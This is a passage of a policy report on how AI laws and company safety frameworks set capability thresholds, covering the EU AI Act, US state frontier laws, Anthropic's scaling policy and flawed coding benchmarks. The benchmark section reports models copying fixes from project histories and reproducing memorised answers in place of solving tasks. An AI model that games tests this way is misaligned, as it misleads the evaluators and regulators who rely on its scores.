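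ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the company offers the others only through an online service with safety filters. The paper gives the smallest model's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the guidelines' figure of 10^23, but this is almost certainly the number for the largest model. The usual estimate for the smallest, based on its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens the paper reports, is about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the guidelines' figure.

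Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could drop the language requirement from its guidelines or count generality within a specialised field. If the Commission kept the compute figure, either change would cover the 98-billion-parameter model, which already has filters, but not the downloadable one that worries them most. They also suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 directly, but Article 51 allows this only for a general-purpose model, so officials would first have to read the definition more broadly.

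Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models, general-purpose or not, would take longer, as the paper says, but it fits the problem better. ESM3's possible danger comes from what it can do with proteins. It would be hard to write a definition of generality that is loose enough to include ESM3 but still excludes a weather model that also makes several kinds of prediction.

### A standard that moves with the frontier

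Even if the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, it would have to decide whether the model matches the most advanced ones, and the Act does not specify in what respect. Suppose one leading model scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in biology, another scores 80 and 90, and a specialist model scores 10 and 90. If a model has to equal the best score in every subject, none of the three qualifies. If one subject is enough, all three do. With an equally weighted average, both leaders score 85 and qualify, while the specialist scores 50 and does not, but someone must choose the subjects and the weights. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission, proposes a single capability score computed from a set of benchmarks.

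The comparison also stops covering a model once other models surpass it, even if it is still as dangerous as before. The percentage rule that a commenter suggested to the Center for AI Policy would do the same.

Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as systemic only if it is tied specifically to a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities. Once a model's capabilities no longer count as high-impact, any threat it poses to public health falls outside this definition, even if the threat has not changed.

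One argument for this is that an old model adds little danger when better ones are available, because anyone who wants help would use a better one. That is reasonable if people can get the better models on similar terms, but not if the newer models have safety filters and account checks while the older one is free to download and modify. Defences against misuse may also improve in the meantime, but comparing models doesn't show whether they have.

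A model is not automatically released from the duties when it falls behind the frontier, because the compute threshold is fixed. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, remains covered unless its provider persuades the Commission that it is no longer among the most advanced. The relative definition therefore tends to exclude older models, while the fixed threshold continues to cover them but also covers more and more ordinary ones. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption for the ordinary models, but also for this older one. The Commission could still designate the older model individually if it showed that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models. A popular model might qualify through its number of users, but a dangerous model with few users would be harder to keep covered.

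Saturated tests cause a different problem. If the best models all score 100%, no later model can score higher, so the standard stops rising. Last year's top models still match the best, and so does any new model that reaches 100%, even on a small budget, so the standard covers more models every year. Comparisons become unreliable even before scores reach 100%. On a 200-question test, the gap between 96% and 94% is four questions, which could be due to luck, so officials could not say with confidence whether the lower-scoring model matches the higher-scoring one.

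### The law in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many rules on high-risk uses of AI. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. The official text of Article 51, consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it learns that the model will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. The provider of a designated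 model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Officials may soon have to judge many claims to these exceptions case by case. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The leading models are at around 10^27 FLOP, so many providers just above the threshold could plausibly argue that their models are not among the most advanced.

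The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions changing the number or adding further thresholds as possibilities.

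Delegated acts can also add benchmarks and indicators to Article 51 and revise the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could therefore decide how many tasks and how much adaptability are enough under point (e), and how to weigh them, without new legislation. Three to six months is quick for rule-making, but it would have been too slow to keep an 80% threshold on MMLU useful. A delegated act that set out how to choose and replace tests would stay useful for longer than one that set a specific score.

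The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation power is especially relevant to a capability trigger because officials no longer have to rely on a provider's own test results. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

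Staffing may be the tighter limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The July amendments require the EU to give adequate resources to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. A team of that size can check a compute estimate against a cloud provider's bills, but it would find it much harder to compare dozens of models with the frontier in every important ability and repeat the comparison as the frontier moves.

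## US state laws and the capability thresholds companies set themselves

Under the EU AI Act, officials judge which models are the most capable, but laws in California, New York and Illinois leave most of that judgement to the companies. The state laws use training compute and revenue to determine which developers they cover. The largest of those developers must publish a safety framework in which they define the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards.

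### Who the three laws cover

The state laws define a frontier model in nearly identical terms. California's law, SB 53, came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it in full. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The last phrase closely resembles the EU's definition, and California, like the EU, doesn't define the terms in it, so in practice the compute threshold probably determines whether most models qualify.

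Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large ones need a safety framework, and in California and New York only they can be fined for breaking these rules.

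Suppose three companies each train a capable model. The first has $600 million in revenue and trains its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so all of the law's duties apply to it. The second uses the same amount of compute but has $5 billion from investors and almost no revenue, so it does not need a framework. The third has $50 billion in revenue but uses only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law does not cover it, however capable its model is.

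New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two figures. The New York dates below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
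|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 (amended March 27, 2026) | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework due from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
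| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Officials recommend updates | Yearly, first by January 1, 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

The review clauses are weaker than the European Commission's power to change its own threshold. California's Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature. New York's new office can write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 figure. If the number needs to change, three legislatures will probably each have to pass a bill.

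The 10^26 FLOP threshold may need to change fairly soon. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue condition limits how many more companies would need a framework, since many of those models will come from the same few companies or from firms too small to need one.

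A compute threshold can miss distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. New York's original version covered these models too, but the March 2026 amendments removed this. California's legislature acknowledged a related gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

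### How far a framework binds a company

A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The laws let each company choose its own tests and pass marks, and require it to hold back a model that crosses a threshold only if its framework says it will.

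But the framework is legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks it. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers, while the EU's maximum is at least 3% of turnover.

In all three states, the company can also change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected its next model to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold first. That would look bad, which is some deterrent, but it would be legal as long as the company followed the procedure and made no misleading statements.

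These rules also give companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to consider "all relevant evidence" is much harder to clearly break than a promise to stop at a particular score on a particular test. New York's law weakens this incentive a little by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's requires them only to describe how they approach it.

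Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year and show it the unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the company complied with the requirements and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework even if the auditor thought the thresholds were far too high.

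There is a decent case for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that companies hold much of the expertise, and that requiring them to disclose their methods and evidence will help governments write better rules later. It adds that California still has to choose well which companies to cover. There is also a political reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the heaviest state bills failed and the ones close to existing industry practice passed. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside checks from their bills before the final versions.

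### Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any state required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds describe how a system could give "uplift", meaning extra help towards causing severe harm. Meta's framework has three levels, which correspond to releasing a model, withholding it, and stopping its development.

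Companies use task suites to decide whether a model fits one of these descriptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a lot about how it did this for biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. ASL-3 required stronger barriers to misuse and security that could stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

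The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required the company to show that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold before releasing it with only the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. If this was in doubt, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Most legal triggers, by contrast, apply only once someone has shown that a system meets the condition.

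According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had already replaced prespecified tests with a general case for safety in October 2024, because tests chosen early might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A review of the policy's first year, in its version history (Anthropic, 2026), had also found that some tests lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which makes it easier to miss a capability the model has.

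Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, underwent a broad set of biological tests. *System card*, a summary of the biological section of Anthropic's published test results, lists long virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions about bioweapons, a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, laboratory and computational biology tasks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials of how much the model helped people acquire a weapon.

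The acquisition trial had a number attached. *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, reports that a control group scored 25% and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. Anthropic divided one by the other:

$$U = \frac{\text{score with the model}}{\text{score without it}} = \frac{63}{25} \approx 2.5$$

The reported ratio was 2.53, and the limit for acceptable risk was 2.8. With the controls at 25%, a score of 70% would have reached the limit, and that score was well within the margin of error. If both scores were wrong by the full margin, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the limit. Anthropic judged 2.53 close enough to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that scored 1.70, under ASL-2.

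Under a ratio threshold, the same model also looks safer if the people in the control group are better informed. No group can score more than 100%, so the ratio can reach 2.8 only if the controls score below about 36%.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It turned them on as a precaution because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg of Epoch AI quote this sentence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and ask how well biorisk evaluations support the decision. The question is fair because a person can write a good plan and still fail in the laboratory.

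The doubt remained as models improved, and in February 2026 Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A large trial that the company supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

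Later results are consistent with this. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57% on a virology exam with images, compared with an expert baseline of 22%. The models compared scored between 79% and 100% on the long virology tasks, so those tasks barely distinguish them. Yet in a new uplift trial, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. The best group scored 68% and the controls 27%, again a ratio of 2.5, but the trial was different, so comparing the two ratios can't show whether the danger grew.

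### What replaced the tests and the pause

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It keeps a threshold for models that can help people who have basic training, for which Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It adds a threshold for models that can substitute for world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, in developing new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

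Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its test results, safeguards and reasoning. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. If the case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a review at other times.

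This is probably a better way to decide about one model than a pass mark on ten tests, but it is much harder to turn into law. Careful people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and a court would have trouble deciding who was right. Anthropic itself writes that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action by the whole industry.

The consequences of crossing a threshold changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the original promise: Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

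- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall.

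A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so crossing a biological threshold does not by itself trigger either promise. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a pause would set the company back most and perhaps be most useful. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

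Anthropic's reason for the change is that a company that stops alone may let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and lose its own ability to do safety research. That could well be true. But if every company reasons the same way, nobody stops, and the thresholds no longer lead to the action they were meant to trigger. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, which would remove the disadvantage of going first.

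Critics had noticed earlier retreats. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing a definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, saying the threats in question did not require that protection.

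The threshold for automated AI research has been difficult to define. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a normal yearly gain of ninefold would become 81-fold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but said that reaching that conclusion took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July.

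California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic changed its pause commitment, and the law did not prevent the change. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and its voluntary policy leaves statutory definitions to documents of that kind. The law requires a company to follow only the framework it publishes under the statute, so a company can make a stricter promise elsewhere and later withdraw it.

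### Task length as a threshold

Anthropic's thresholds are troublesome partly because they require combining many different tests. METR offers a single number for comparison, the time horizon. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

To find it, evaluators time people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

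$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%. If $b$ were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 90% of the time on tasks of up to 3. A legislator who read "27 hours" as the length of job the model can be trusted with would be badly misled.

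METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, a state that reviewed a threshold once a year would find it wrong by a factor of about ten. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend holds for that set, models will pass 40 hours, a full working week, in about two months.

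Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks no longer show how far ahead the models are. Much of the remaining work is hard to score because no program can check the answer. Testing people on longer tasks also takes a lot of time. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 27 hours takes about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, and tasks ten times as long would take twenty years.

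A time horizon would still be a more meaningful trigger than a multiple-choice score, since it is closer to what an unsupervised system could do. Its main weakness for a law on catastrophic risk is its subject matter, because a 27-hour horizon in software is useful evidence about cyberattacks and automated AI research but little evidence of whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

### A federal definition that officials keep up to date

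In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, proposed taking the definition of a frontier model out of statutes. Congress would instead direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, to develop the definition and revise it regularly. CAISI would consult the private sector and base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address.

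The Center for Data Innovation argues that compute rules can treat models with identical capabilities differently. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would still copy the 10^26 compute threshold. A single federal definition could keep state definitions from diverging. SB 53 already directs California's reviewers to align with a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

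Anthropic had full access to its own model and a large set of tests, but still could not say whether the model had crossed a threshold the company had written itself. This is a reason to doubt that CAISI could make the same judgment for every developer, with less access. CSIS notes that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, but these are voluntary, and a company that declined might never have its model classified. Consulting the private sector makes sense because companies know the models best, though they also have an interest in how the models are classified.

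The proposal's aims of defining the category by dangerous capabilities and keeping it to a relatively small number of models can also conflict. If 200 models could one day help an amateur make a pathogen, CAISI couldn't both cover them all and keep the category small. Congress would have to say which aim comes first. Otherwise CAISI would be deciding how much risk to accept while appearing only to update a technical term.

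An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In federal usage the term now covers even spam filters, so it does not mark a threshold of capability.

### Regulating large developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of sorting models. A law could cover, for example, companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers partly at the company level, because their risky products change quickly.

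Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the earlier bill with a compute threshold. Reasoning before it answered made the model much better at mathematics and coding, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in those subjects. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, but a spending threshold would have covered OpenAI and everything it built.

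Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that training compute is becoming hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the compute used to produce synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. It is also unclear whether a small model is covered if it uses a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Each state could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the answer that kept them under the threshold. They argue that measuring dangerous properties directly is no easier, because experts disagree about what those properties are and how to detect them. Much of the value of regulation at this stage lies in gathering evidence while those questions are unresolved.

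The three state laws already partly take this approach with their revenue condition. But a company must also have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the laws also have the problems of compute thresholds. Revenue is also a poor sign of what a young company can build. The well-funded startup in the earlier example, with $5 billion from investors and few sales, would easily meet a spending threshold.

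The obvious objection to company-based rules is that a small company may one day build a dangerous model, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. If better algorithms keep making each dangerous ability cheaper to develop, small companies will eventually develop them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only ones, and frontier development currently costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which limits it to five to ten American firms. Their approach therefore suits finding new risks better than controlling known ones, since a company that downloads a capable open model and removes its safeguards might spend almost nothing.

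Spending needs a definition too. Someone has to decide whether a search engine's data centres count as AI spending, and how to treat a laboratory that rents computing from its own investor. Accountants already deal with questions like these, and financial audits exist. A harder problem is that a spending threshold identifies which companies to watch, but not when one of their models becomes dangerous. Regulators who wanted to require stronger safeguards at that point would still need someone to write a capability threshold.

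## SWE-bench Verified and the ways fixed tests stop working

One of OpenAI's capability thresholds depended partly on a public coding test. The company's safety framework set a medium risk level for models that could act on their own, and a key part of that level was the ability to complete software work without help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company tried an existing test called SWE-bench, found that it made models look weaker than they were, and released a corrected version in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

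### A test made from real repairs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from past repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. In each case someone reported a problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and someone else fixed it and added tests for the fix. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests failed before the original repair and passed afterwards, so they check whether the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the new code has broken anything. A model solves the task only if its fix passes every test.

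A computer can score such a task without human help, and the task comes from real software work. But the people who wrote the issue reports were writing to colleagues, and their tests only had to suit the fix they had in mind. In one task, a program ignored an option, and the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

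OpenAI asked 93 developers to find tasks like this. Three developers rated each of the 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 for unclear instructions and for unfair tests, and a single rating of 2 or more removed a task. These ratings and a few other checks removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and called the set SWE-bench Verified. Most of the 500 were small. A developer could fix 196 of them in under 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 33.2%, about twice its score on the original test.

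When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, it gave two warnings that would matter to anyone attaching legal duties to the score. Models trained on internet text had probably seen the public code that the tasks came from, and scores depended heavily on the test setup. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with one setup and 28.3% with another.

### The audit of February 2026

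The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.9% by about August 2025, but it rose only six points in the next six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person:

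- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details that the instructions never mentioned. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the model had no reason to do. One original repair had solved three problems, but the instructions described only one of them.
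- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it doesn't mean that most of the test was broken. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set, and the engineers left 362 tasks unreviewed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the test "Flawed".

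OpenAI also looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Google's model did this once from the task's ID alone. Separately, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have added it.

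OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. There is good evidence that leaks existed at three companies, but weaker evidence of how much they mattered, because OpenAI did not estimate how many tasks had leaked or how many points the leaks added.

If the 82 flawed tasks were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least 50 of them. The score alone doesn't show whether the model had memorized the answers, whether it guessed the unstated requirements well, or whether the engineers had judged some tasks too harshly.

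### Two successors

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher judged 200 broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

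The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from the projects' own histories instead of solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A regulator who switched from SWE-bench Verified to its recommended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 would have needed a third test before the end of the year.

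The coding company Cognition tried to avoid these faults by having people write tasks specifically for a test. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed the problems that would make them reject a change, and a model's change scores zero if it has any of them. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, including some on style and readability that a language model judges.

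This standard is much stricter than passing tests. One task required a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed because later edits to the function would affect only the first line. On the hundred hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%, the best result at the launch in June 2026.

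FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October, with larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares the same eight models on it and on version 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
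| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

On version 1.1, 11 points separate the best model from the worst. On version 2.0, the gap is 28 points.

Asking whether a maintainer would accept a change makes sense for a law about AI replacing programmers. It is less suitable for a law about cyberattacks, since an attacker doesn't care whether the code is tidy. A trigger based on FrontierCode could therefore fire too late for a cyberattack law, even if every score were accurate.

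### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 language-model tests. Their index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

Here $SE$ is the size of the difference that chance alone could easily produce. If the top five models have nearly equal scores, $R$ is near 0 and $S$ is near 1. The researchers count an $S$ of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests reached that level.

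New tests were saturated only somewhat less often than old ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of these results, gives saturation rates of 54.5% for tests more than five years old and 42.9% for tests less than two years old. The difference is not statistically significant. A legislator who picks a recent test therefore has a fair chance of picking one already saturated.

The labels behind the count of 29 are sensitive to how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate $SE$ as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a hypothetical 500-question test where the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 77%, the index is just under 0.90 (high) with the square root, about 22 questions, but 0.09 (low) with all 500. When the researchers used the full number of questions for all 60 tests, the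 ranking hardly changed, but only 18.3% of the tests kept the same label. Officials could reasonably use the index to decide which test to replace first, but a label this sensitive shouldn't have legal effects of its own.

On a saturated test, a fixed cutoff triggers regulation too early, and a cutoff set relative to the best score triggers it almost at random. Tests that measure a danger directly are an exception. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation on a valid test can mean that models have solved the task. If the task is to plan a working attack, the law is meant to cover every model that can do it.

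### Contamination

Suppose a model can really solve 72% of the kind of tasks on a test. This is an invented case, in which 40% of the questions have leaked into its training data and it answers 98% of those correctly. Its score is then

$$0.60 \times 72\% + 0.40 \times 98\% = 43.2\% + 39.2\% = 82.4\%$$

A legal trigger set at 80% fires even though the model's true ability is 72%. It would have fired once about 31% of the questions had leaked. With 40% leaked, it fires for any model with a true ability of 68% or more, which makes 68% the law's effective threshold.

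Contamination makes a trigger fire too early, and more so for some companies than others. A rival with the same ability that had carefully removed the test from its training data would score 72%, stay outside the law and have fewer duties than the less careful company. The law would then unintentionally reward companies for keeping tests out of their training data, which may not be a bad incentive.

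The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write new questions that are just as hard as the old ones and compare the scores. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on the older GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest did about equally well on both sets.

Anthropic has since made a similar comparison with CharXiv, a test of questions about charts in scientific papers. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on rewritten ones. All the models compared did slightly better on the rewritten set, which suggests that memorising had little effect, provided the two sets were equally hard. If the rewritten questions were five points easier, a model that gained three points from leaks would still score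 two points higher on the rewritten set.

Such comparisons are also possible only for some tests. Anthropic found many of the images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. It could not easily write equally difficult replacements, so it left out the MMMU-Pro results. The published comparisons may therefore come from the tests where contamination is easiest to deal with.

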